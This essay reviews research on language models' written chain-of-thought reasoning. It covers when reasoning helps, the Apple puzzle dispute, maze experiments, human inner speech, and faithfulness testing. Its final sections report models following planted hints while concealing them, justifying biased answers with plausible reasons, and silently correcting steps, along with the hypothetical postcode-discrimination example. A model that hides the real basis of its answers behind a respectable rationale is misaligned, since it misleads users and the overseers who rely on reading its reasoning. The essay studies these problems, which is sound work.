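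However, symbolic tasks no longer always benefit from written reasoning. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on the letters in words, such as recognising palindromes. Gemma4-31B scored almost the same with reasoning on and off on four tasks where it was already close to perfect, and Qwen3.6-27B did worse on palindromes with reasoning on. A strong model can do some of this work in a few forward passes, in which case written steps add little. The type of task is therefore only a rough guide, because the benefit also depends on whether the problem needs more dependent steps than the model can manage without writing, which varies by model.

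Reasoning also fails to help when the model doesn't check the right thing. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) studies how sources influence the judgement of three of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B. Whether reasoning was on or off, all four models gave little weight to sources with a specious method, but sources with specious numbers influenced them about as much as sound ones did.

These tests don't overturn the pattern Sprague and colleagues found. But none repeats the survey's broad comparison on current models, so it's unclear how much the smaller gains outside mathematics have grown, if at all.

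### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Written reasoning can help or hurt on common-sense puzzles. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended reasoning helped with questions about social intentions, where the literal reading of a sentence is wrong and the model has to reconsider it. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics. The paper attributes this to the model sometimes starting with the right answer and then reasoning its way to a wrong one.

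According to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), long reasoning is also associated with failure on theory-of-mind questions, which ask what a person in a story believes or wants. The models tended to start from the multiple-choice options and look for a justification of each. Having them reach a conclusion before matching it to an option made them harder to mislead. Limiting the length of their reasoning also helped.

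In an agent, reasoning can also replace an action that would have worked. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a coordinating model that could run searches and code. With reasoning on, it sometimes did a calculation in its written reasoning and got it wrong, while the version without reasoning called the code tool. In another case, it formed a theory and searched for confirmation instead of searching for the answer directly. It also once concluded that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without trying to open it. These failures are hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is.

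Studies of overlong reasoning often find that accuracy rises with length and then falls. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model can split a problem into 4 steps, each with a 90% chance of success, 8 steps at 97%, or 16 steps at 98%. If one failure ruins the answer, the model succeeds 66%, 78% and 72% of the time, respectively. Going from 8 steps to 16 makes each step only slightly more reliable, which is not enough to offset the added chances of failure. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites research that explains the pattern by this kind of accumulated error and finds that stronger models do best with shorter chains. The paper itself attributes the decline more to limits in the network's attention, the mechanism that retrieves earlier text.

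Some written reasoning is wasted. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on trivial problems, reasoning models can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models and improve only marginally. Some keep reasoning even after being given the correct answer or told to answer directly.

It is harder to show that length itself causes errors. In one study that *The Deterministic Horizon* cites, wrong responses contained 225% more tokens than correct ones and 418% more switches between approaches. But hard problems produce both long chains and wrong answers, and a model that is stuck will keep trying, which makes its response longer. Experiments that limit the length on the same questions, like the one on theory of mind, are more convincing.

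### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The best-known criticism of reasoning models, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025), compared models with and without reasoning on four puzzles that could be made gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

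"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek's R1, which it compared with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. On the easiest puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, reasoning helped considerably. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles got harder, although they were usually well below their token limits.

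One comparison by Shojaee and colleagues controlled for extra computation by giving both kinds of model the same total number of tokens. The ordinary models could use theirs for many short attempts, and succeeded if any attempt was right. This favors the ordinary models, because in practice someone has to identify the right attempt. The two kinds of model did about equally well on MATH-500, but the reasoning models still did better on the medium puzzles. There, one long chain worked better than many short ones, as the claim about stored results predicts for problems with many dependent steps.

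The argument began when *The Illusion of Thinking* concluded that reasoning models may be meeting "fundamental barriers". *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgments credit Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied that the tests failed to separate the ability to reason from the ability to write out a long answer. Its three main objections were that the models had limited room for their output, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty.

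The objection about impossible puzzles is serious where it applies. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. No more than five pairs can cross in a boat that holds three, so it is unfair to count a model's failure with six or more pairs against it. But Shojaee and colleagues also report failures with three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves and Claude made only about four valid ones.

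The models' output limit of 64,000 tokens doesn't explain all the failures either. If each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens, a single list of moves would fit for up to 12 disks. Yet Claude began to fail at 8 disks, which needs 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens.

Occasional slips explain more of the collapse. A model that gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99.9% of the time would finish 255 moves 77% of the time, 1,023 moves 36% of the time and 4,095 moves less than 2% of the time. On a graph, that looks like a sudden collapse even though the model is no worse at any single move. Slips would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help the models, which surprised the researchers. The puzzle is a textbook problem, so the models probably already knew the method and failed to carry it out. But a fixed rate of slips can't fully explain the results, because Claude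 got past 100 correct moves with 10 disks and made its first error before move 50 with 12.

The *Comment* and Apple's test partly concern different abilities. If a model writes a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, it shows that it knows the method. The *Comment* would count that as evidence of reasoning, and for most practical purposes the program is the better answer. Apple's test measures whether a model can carry out a long procedure in text without losing its place. That is reasonable to test if the text is supposed to serve as working memory, and these models did poorly at it.

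But their failures don't establish a permanent limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro later did about as well as a conventional planner in tests by Corrêa and colleagues, which also allowed no tools. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles cover only a narrow range of reasoning.

### Whether the steps have to make sense

None of these experiments shows that models benefit from what the steps mean. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training examples included a record of a standard search algorithm, A*, listing each square it considered, the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left. Because A* has exact rules, software could check every line a model wrote, which nobody can do with loose English.

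They trained one model on 500,000 mazes with only the solutions, a second with the correct search records as well, and a third with records taken from other mazes. The third model's records had the right form but nothing to do with the maze in front of it. On new mazes of the same kind, the models scored as follows:

| Training data | Correct paths | Valid search records among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
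| Solutions only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct records | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Records from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

Irrelevant records helped about as much as correct ones, and more when training used a different kind of maze. The model trained on irrelevant records solved 89.1% of new mazes of that kind, while the model trained on correct records solved 56.2%.

Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the score of the model trained on correct records from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The check is strict, since a single illegal step among thousands of tokens invalidates the whole record, which may still contain a lot of useful work. But that strictness doesn't explain why the model trained on other mazes' records never produced a valid one.

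These results are strong evidence against the idea that steps must make sense to be useful. It is less clear why the irrelevant records helped. A record of another maze can't store results for this one in the ordinary way, so a likely explanation is that the records gave the model extra computation, as rows of dots did for some specially trained models. Training on the records may also have taught the model general facts about mazes, such as which squares are next to each other, and the scores don't show how much each explanation contributed.

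The model trained on correct records may even have been at a disadvantage, because it had to get a very long search right to produce its path. In a further experiment, replacing a small share of the correct records with irrelevant ones lowered accuracy, and replacing most of them raised it again. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. Perhaps a model trained on a mixture doesn't learn whether to rely on what it has written.

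However, irrelevant text did not help in He and colleagues' version of the shell game, where every move depends on the last. Mazes evidently allow more of the work to be done in parallel. He and colleagues also took away text that a trained model already relied on, while Valmeekam and colleagues trained models that had never had such text to rely on. A model could do badly when it loses text it relies on, even if another model had learned to do the task without it.

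The maze models were small and had never learned a human language, so their records initially had only the meaning the algorithm gave them. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results from fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, an ordinary language model, on the maze data. But a large model learns to use words the way people do from a huge amount of text, and a maze experiment can't show how much those habits contribute to its reasoning in English.

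The maze experiments also cast doubt on using the length of the records to measure effort. The rank correlation between record length and search difficulty was 0.98 on familiar mazes but only 0.02 on an unfamiliar kind. The model had learned how long its records usually were for mazes like those in training.

*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the tokens a model writes from the text a person reads in them. The tokens carry the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next, and can do so whether or not that state matches their meaning in English. A written "2776" can be both a stored result for the model and a correct statement for the reader. The experiments with prompts, puzzles and shell games give good reason to think that stored results help when steps depend on one another. That could be true even if the model didn't use the tokens as a reader would interpret them, and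 in the mazes it demonstrably didn't.

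## What human inner speech can and cannot tell us

The term "internal monologue" suggests that a model uses its text much as people use the voice in their heads. If inner speech helps people think, it seems more plausible that written text could help a model in a similar way. Psychologists have tested whether inner speech helps, and found that it depends a lot on the task.

### Children who talk to themselves

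Young children often talk while they play or work, even when nobody else is around. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described this in the 1920s and took it as a sign of immaturity, because the children weren't adapting what they said to a listener. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought the children were using speech to guide themselves. Cameron Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, gives the example of tying shoelaces. Children struggle to remember the order of the moves, so many cultures teach a rhyme about rabbit ears. On Vygotsky's account, a child first hears such instructions from an adult, then says them aloud, and finally says them silently.

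Psychologists call talking aloud to oneself private speech. It usually begins at age two or three, is most common at around five, and then gives way to whispering and muttering as silent inner speech takes over. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) reviews the evidence for this sequence. Some adults still use private speech.

Vygotsky also thought that speech changes form when it becomes silent. People already know what they are thinking about, so they can leave out the subject and think in something like notes. Words pick up private associations too, so "interview" might mean next week's appointment and all the worry about it. Fernyhough later proposed that inner speech is normally condensed in this way and expands into fuller dialogue under stress or when a task is difficult.

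In Vygotsky's account, speech that serves only the speaker tends to lose what a listener would need. A chain of thought written in full sentences is therefore more like a child talking aloud than like an adult's usual inner speech. The account also gives some reason to doubt that models' reasoning will stay readable. The comparison is loose, but Korbak and colleagues fear a similar change in models whose training rewards only the final answer.

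Later studies mostly support the idea that private speech is useful. Children talk to themselves more as tasks get harder, and in some studies the children who talk more also do better. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough cite a comparison of children aged 5 to 17 in which the older children still talked aloud, but talking more was linked to better performance only among the five-year-olds.

These correlations don't show that the talking helped. According to Buckner, inner speech peaks earlier in children who score higher on intelligence tests, so ability might explain both the talking and the better performance. Difficulty can instead make talking look harmful, because hard tasks produce both more talking and more mistakes, as with long chains of thought. It is also hard to tell which children are using speech at all. A quiet child might be talking silently, and three- and four-year-olds comment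 aloud more when somebody else is in the room.

### Keeping the inner voice busy

A better test is to stop people from talking to themselves. In articulatory suppression, people repeat a word aloud while they do another task, which makes it hard to say anything else silently. Any second task is distracting, so researchers compare the results with those from a nonverbal task such as foot tapping.

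Emerson and Miyake (2003), in *The role of inner speech in task switching*, used this method with people switching between arithmetic operations. Articulatory suppression greatly increased the switch cost, which is the extra time someone takes when the operation changes, for example from adding to subtracting. In three further experiments, Emerson and Miyake varied the cues, the difficulty of the tasks and the number of tasks. Only the cues changed the effect of suppression, which was smaller when the display made clear what to do. They concluded that people use inner speech to remind themselves of the next task.

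In a follow-up by Miyake and colleagues, suppression increased the delay from switching tasks when the cue was a single letter, such as S, but not when it was the full word "SHAPE". Participants seem to have used inner speech to fill out the abbreviated instruction, a small human version of instruction expansion.

Researchers can also let people talk to themselves and record the activity of the muscles in the larynx. *Inner speech sustains predictable task switching* (2016) reports that people used inner speech more when they had to keep track of the next operation themselves. Inner speech was also linked more to the mixing cost, the general slowdown from having to handle two tasks even on turns when the task stays the same, than to the switch cost, the extra slowdown on turns when the task changes. So inner speech may mainly help people keep the plan in mind, while some other process makes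 the switch.

The evidence on planning is weaker. It comes mostly from puzzles such as the Tower of London, in which people move rings between poles to match a given arrangement. Children solved fewer of these puzzles while repeating a word, but foot tapping didn't have the same effect. Repeating a word hurt performance most in the children who had talked aloud most when they were free to do so, but only if the researchers had told them to plan ahead.

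In one study reviewed by Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, adults needed more moves to solve these puzzles when their inner speech was suppressed, but in another, suppression made no difference. Adults' performance depends more on visual and spatial memory than on verbal memory, presumably because they can picture the rings. A language model solving the Tower of Hanoi in text has no picture to look at, so the adult results don't show that it could solve the puzzle without writing out its steps.

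Suppression experiments can also exaggerate the role of language. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* describes a test of whether people understand that someone else holds a false belief. A verbal distraction seemed to disrupt this understanding and a non-verbal one didn't, but when other researchers matched the two distractions more closely for difficulty, both were similarly disruptive. A non-verbal task such as foot tapping may be too easy to be a fair comparison. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* also points out that researchers use many different suppression tasks, which makes their results hard to compare.

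This objection is weaker against Emerson and Miyake's study. Repeating a word should have been about equally distracting whatever the cue, yet its effect depended on the cue. If people had merely been overloaded, the effect probably would also have depended on how difficult the tasks were, but it didn't.

### People who report little inner speech

Some people say that they rarely or never experience an inner voice. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) proposed the name anendophasia for a lack of inner speech. From 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire, they recruited 47 who reported a lot of inner speech and 46 who reported little, and gave both groups four tasks:

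| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Recall five unrelated words in order | 4.19 correct | 3.69 correct |
| Recall five words that sound alike | 3.43 correct | 3.02 correct |
| Recognise a rhyme from pictures, similar spelling (sock, clock) | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Recognise a rhyme from pictures, different spelling (drawer, door) | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Alternate between adding and subtracting with no cue | 94.6% | 93.2% |
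| Compare silhouettes of cats and dogs | 95.6% | 95.5% |

People with less inner speech were reliably worse at remembering words and recognising rhymes, though they were not significantly slower at the rhymes. The groups did not reliably differ on the other two tasks. The main measure in the silhouette task was speed, because people take longer to see that two cats are different than to tell a cat from a dog. If silently naming the animals caused this delay, it should have been smaller in people with less inner speech, but it was the same in both groups.

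The gap in memory and rhyming between people with more and less inner speech disappeared among those who said they had talked aloud during the task. This fits Vygotsky's idea that private and inner speech serve the same function. But participants chose whether to talk aloud, and only 13 of the 46 with less inner speech did so in the memory task. Nedergaard and Lupyan also warn that their study had limited power to detect interactions of this kind.

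The study had an 80% chance of detecting a group difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect on task switching. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and they acknowledge that another trait, such as conscientiousness, could explain some of the results. Four people in the group with less inner speech were not native English speakers, compared with none in the other group. That imbalance could be chance, and four people probably can't account for the whole gap between the groups on rhymes, but they may have widened it.

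The result on task switching is probably consistent with Emerson and Miyake's, despite appearances. Repeating a word keeps people from using the inner speech they normally rely on and gives them little time to find a substitute, while people who have never relied on inner speech may have found one years ago. Some participants told Nedergaard that they tapped their index finger for one kind of task and their middle finger for the other, according to the University of Copenhagen (2024). Experiments that take away a language model's text have the same ambiguity.

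*Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, a published commentary on the study, accepts that the findings are original but rejects the conclusion that some people have no inner speech at all. The objection seems right, because many of the people with low scores reported having some inner speech, and questionnaires measure what people notice. Someone could produce silent speech without being aware of its sound. The study is good evidence for the weaker claim that people can do some tasks equally well with much less experience of an inner voice.

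### Whether thought needs language

Plato described thinking as a conversation that the soul has with itself. Few researchers now go that far, but several philosophers argue that language helps with some kinds of thought. Peter Carruthers argues that the mind has many specialised systems, and that sentences in inner speech let them combine their information. Andy Clark treats language as a tool that makes problems easier for a brain that is mainly good at completing patterns. For example, a label can direct attention to something that matters, and putting a thought into a sentence helps a person keep it in mind while examining it.

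The best-known experiment on Carruthers's side tests how people find their bearings. To work out that something is to the left of a blue wall, a person has to combine the layout of the room with the colour of the wall. Buckner recounts that adults who were repeating sentences did worse at this, and that children's success correlated with their ability to produce phrases like "to the left of the blue wall".

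The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues argue that language is mainly a tool for communication. In brain scans, the regions that respond when people read or listen respond little when the same people do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, can still do these tasks. Buckner uses this work to support the view that the brain's language system is fairly "thin" and that most reasoning happens elsewhere.

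The evidence from aphasia shows that adults can do some kinds of reasoning without working language. It doesn't rule out Clark's view, because people with aphasia had language for decades before their injury, and it could have helped to build abilities that now work without it. The evidence also doesn't show that language makes no difference. In a study that Buckner cites, people with aphasia could think in abstract categories but were slower and less accurate.

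People with aphasia may still use inner speech even when they have difficulty speaking. Most participants in a small pilot study, *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, said they used it often. This caveat matters less for the most severe cases, in which people can barely understand or produce a sentence.

If the distractions were properly matched, the suppression experiments rule out the idea that language is only for talking to others. They can't show that inner speech is the medium of thought, because it could help people think in the way a shopping list helps them shop.

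Both sides' evidence is consistent with the modest view that words are one of several ways to keep track of a task, and that they suit some tasks better than others. The two sides still disagree about how much language changes the other systems during childhood, which studies of adults can't easily settle.

### From people to language models

Buckner accepts much of Fedorenko's picture. He argues that if language is only one part of human intelligence, a language model is a poor candidate for a whole mind but could serve as inner speech in a larger system. Huang and colleagues' robot is one of his examples. He also describes agents built by Cédric Colas and colleagues that use a language model to invent their own goals. In a simulated kitchen, these agents combined goals they had already met, such as chopping an orange carrot, into new ones, such as cooking two orange ingredients.

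These systems show that text can coordinate separate components, which is roughly what Carruthers thinks inner speech does. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan has objected that inner speech can't do this in people, because a silent sound doesn't come with its own interpretation. Buckner suggests that AI systems could help settle the question. SayCan's policy failed on everyday wording, which suggests that text can link the parts of a system only if each part has learned to interpret it.

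Some of his other examples are less like inner speech than they seem. In Tree of Thoughts, software has the model write several partial solutions, evaluates them and searches among them, which a person would need a pen and paper to do. This method raised GPT-4's success rate from 7.3% unaided to 74% in the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.

Researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology tested the idea in a small recurrent network. They trained it on several memory tasks and gave it self-directed speech and separate memory slots. It did best when it had both the speech and more than one slot. The network wasn't trained on a huge body of human writing, so it can't have been imitating the way people explain their reasoning, a possibility that is hard to rule out with a large language model. But the tasks were simple and artificial, and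 the result can't show how much a model like GPT-5 gains from reasoning in words.

Human inner speech differs most clearly from a language model's in the order of learning. A child can see, grasp and want things before it can speak, while a language model is trained on text first and developers add cameras, tools and robot bodies afterwards. Damage to a person's language system can leave their reasoning intact because other brain systems carry out much of it. We shouldn't expect the same of a language model, which learned nearly everything it can do by predicting text. The human evidence therefore can't establish whether a model could reason without words.

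People can also keep thinking when they stop talking. In studies that interrupt people at random moments, about 22% of their reports describe a definite thought without words or images, such as wondering whether a friend will arrive in a car or a pickup truck. Buckner wonders whether saying "um" might give people extra time to think, as rows of dots give some models extra computation. It might, but a person could get the same time by staying silent, whereas an ordinary language model computes only while it is reading or producing tokens.

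Finally, inner speech is short-lived. In the standard model of human working memory, the sound of a word fades within a second or two unless the person rehearses it. An AI model's monologue stays in the context window word for word until software removes it, so it is more like written notes than a voice. It is also far easier to study. Psychologists rely on questionnaires, twitches of the larynx and people's sometimes mistaken accounts of their own minds, while an AI researcher with access to the raw text can read every word, change one and run the model again. However, reading the full text may not be enough to tell why the model gave its answer.

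## Whether the monologue states the real reasons

A chain of thought usually reads like an explanation of the answer that follows it, but it is faithful only if it states the factors that produced that answer. Much of the disagreement among researchers who test for faithfulness comes from testing for different things.

### Two systems that write the same words

Suppose two systems decide on loan applications. For one applicant, both write: "The income is $3,000 a month. Repayments would be $1,400, or 47% of income. The limit is 40%, so reject." The first system works out its decision from these lines, so if someone changes the income in the text to $4,000, the share falls to 35% and the system approves the loan. The second system rejects everyone from certain postcodes and has learned to write a respectable reason first. Editing its text doesn't change its decision, but a reader who sees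 only the unedited text can't tell the two systems apart.

People who ask whether a chain of thought is faithful may want to know one of three things: whether the text influences the answer; whether it mentions a particular influence on the answer, such as the postcode; or whether it includes every important reason. The text influences the answer only in the calculator case.

The answers can differ for the same text. Suppose the calculator applies a 40% limit in some postcodes and a 50% limit elsewhere. Its text still influences the decision, and the applicant's income is one of the real reasons. But the text leaves out the postcode, even though the applicant would have got the loan in one with the 50% limit.

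*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires both influence and completeness, and also sound reasoning. The last requirement seems out of place, because a system that reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately is faithful in the usual sense, and its text would be very useful to anyone trying to fix it.

### Planting a hint

It is hard to check whether a text mentions what influenced the answer, because normally nobody knows what did. Researchers get around this by supplying an influence themselves. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual procedure:

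1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to B.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Another language model usually does the checking.

An early example is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues. In one test, the correct option was in the same position in every example in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position on new questions. According to Barez and colleagues, this lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the models justified the wrong answers in their chains of thought without ever mentioning the pattern.

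Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether reasoning models state their real reasons in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, they planted hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models often followed the hints without saying so. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

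These figures apply only to answers that a planted hint had changed, and they concern a single omission in each chain of thought. The rest of the text may have been accurate, so the figures don't mean that 75% of Claude's chains of thought are false.

The rates also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 mentioned such cues 59% of the time, according to Barez and colleagues. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8% for the same model and attributes the difference from Anthropic's 39% to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model.

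However, the tests agree that R1 leaves out the hint in at least a quarter of the cases where it matters, and that training a model to reason seems to make it mention hints more often. In Chua and Evans's test, the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 mentioned the cues only 7% of the time. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran over 9,000 test cases and also found that models systematically underreport hints.

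### Cutting and editing the reasoning

To find out whether the text influences the answer, researchers can change the text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a model of 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, typically about four sentences long. The researchers then altered them in four ways:

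1. They cut the chain off after each sentence and made the model answer at once.
2. They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
3. They had a language model reword the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, and then let the original model continue.
4. They replaced the whole chain with dots.

If a model gives the same answer no matter how early its written reasoning is cut off, it had probably settled on that answer before writing the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues call this post-hoc reasoning. They point out that such reasoning can still be faithful, because a model could settle on an answer early and then accurately state why.

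In one example, the model's written working clearly influenced its answer. The question was about a population in which 30% own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two and chose 7.2%, the correct answer. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its working, it continued to 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. It wasn't simply picking the nearest option, because 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

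The results varied widely between tasks. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, but on three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10% of the time. The model could already answer 82% to 96% of those science questions without any reasoning, so it had little need for a chain of thought. Rewording the chains barely affected accuracy, so the model probably wasn't storing hidden information in its choice of words. The dots didn't improve accuracy, which matches the result of Wei and colleagues' experiments.

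The influence of the written reasoning on the model's answers was a poor guide to whether it was useful. The model's answers depended more on its reasoning in LogiQA, a set of logic questions, than in any other task except AQuA, yet its accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%. A chain of thought can change many answers with little gain in accuracy because some of the changes are for the worse.

Larger models tended to rely on their text less. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than the one with 175 billion did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often predict the answer without the reasoning. On addition problems, where they could control the difficulty, they also found that models relied less on the text as the sums got easier.

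However, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) raises a problem with comparing models this way. A weak model that favours option A may choose A both with and without a chain of thought, so it appears to ignore its reasoning. Once the measure accounts for such preferences, weak models' high unfaithfulness scores become low. This suggests that the measure mostly tracks how well a model can do the task, which weakens the case for using a smaller model for the sake of faithfulness.

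*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports similar results for 16 more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and a version of Claude Opus. The test removes one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checks whether the answer changes, on school mathematics problems and on judging whether a text is positive or negative. Removing a sentence changed the general-purpose models' answers less than 18% of the time, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative". Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning depended much more on individual steps.

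Calling the written steps "decorative" is probably too strong, because a model can often recover a deleted step. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still answers 12 after "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from its chain about the square root of 144, but it could easily have remembered that answer. Judging whether a film review is positive hardly needs written steps, so it is a poor task for finding reasoning that matters. A fairer test would use problems that the model can't solve without writing.

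It isn't clear that we should want a model's written reasoning to strongly influence its answer. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes how Turpin and colleagues' results rule out a simple picture in which the question determines the text and the text alone determines the answer. But *Post-hoc reasoning in chain of thought* summarises an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that faithfulness doesn't require this picture to be true. If a model can already produce the right answer but makes a mistake in its written reasoning, most users would rather have the right answer than one that follows from the mistake.

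Models sometimes correct themselves without saying so. Barez and colleagues describe cases of this from Arcuschin and colleagues' *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They imagine a model that writes that a triangle's longest side is 16, when it should be 13, and later uses 13 without comment. The user gets a correct answer, but the text no longer shows how the model reached it.

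Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent way to see the model's real reasoning. Each of their tests can rule out one way for the text to be unfaithful, but passing all of them wouldn't prove it is faithful. The calculator with two different limits would pass them all.

### When a hint works without being named

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests count too many chains of thought as unfaithful. A network carries out many computations in parallel, but a chain of thought is a single sequence of words, so it has to leave some of them out. On this view, a chain that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. A hint can also shape the written steps without appearing in them. If the professor's opinion leads a model to consider B first, and the model then writes a decent argument for B, that argument may determine the answer.

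They first repeated the standard test on three small models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The hint was the professor's opinion, a label in the prompt's metadata that gave the answer, or black squares beside the suggested option. In at least 80% of the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought didn't mention the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava put these supposedly unfaithful chains through two other tests. In one, they replaced the chain with three dots but left the hint in the prompt. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with the black squares. In the other, they altered the network's weights to make the model unlearn a single reasoning step, then asked for the answer with no chain of thought. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer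 when the model unlearned it.

In larger models, the results depended on the hint. When Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B wrote chains that didn't mention the black squares hint, replacing those chains with dots changed up to 72% of answers. With the metadata hint, the replacement changed almost none, except for Qwen3-32B on one set of questions.

The researchers also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the text. For a question x and its original chain c, let x′ be the question with the hint and c′ the chain the model writes after seeing it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, averaged over many questions, then

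direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose the model gives B a 10% chance without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old chain raises this to 25%, a direct effect of 15 points. Removing the hint but keeping the chain it prompted gives 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points. In this invented case, the hint has a larger effect through the chain than directly, even if the chain never mentions it.

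With the professor hint, every indirect effect in the small models differed reliably from zero. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, which gives the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. In Qwen3-32B, however, the written reasoning after the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

This is good evidence that a chain of thought can influence the answer even when it omits the hint, but it doesn't show that the chain states the model's reasons. A model that invented an argument for B and then followed it would also show a large indirect effect. A reader still can't tell from the text whether the professor's opinion decided the answer, just as the rejected applicant can't find out about the postcode.

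Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is that models are more likely to mention the hint if they get more attempts. In 16 attempts, gemma-3-4b had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference for any of the three with the metadata or the black squares. The researchers take the improvement as a sign that the single attempts were incomplete.

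But a user normally sees one attempt. If each attempt has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 attempts will mention it about 90% of the time, so the figure is compatible with a model that usually leaves the professor out of its monologue.

The model that judged whether chains mentioned the hint was also unreliable. It missed 69% of real mentions, and 64% of the mentions it reported weren't real. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and unlearning tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. That check doesn't fix the problem for the 16 attempts, since each attempt is another chance for the judge to report a mention that isn't there.

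Critics of the hint test are right that it measures something narrower than its reputation suggests. It shows whether a model reports a known influence on its answer, and a bad score doesn't prove that the written reasoning had no effect on that answer. But the critics don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and reporting known influences is exactly what many people want from the text.

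### How Claude adds 36 and 59

All of these tests infer what happens inside the model from its behaviour. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku more directly in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They identified patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts and traced how these patterns affect one another and the output.

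When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, it uses at least two paths in parallel. One path estimates the sum and another works out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. But if someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests this is because Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic inside the network.

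The example shows that a model's account of its own computation can be wrong, but it isn't a test of a chain of thought, because Claude gave the explanation after the answer. If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it might have used the carry. Barez and colleagues go further than the result supports when they list the addition among their evidence of unfaithful chains of thought.

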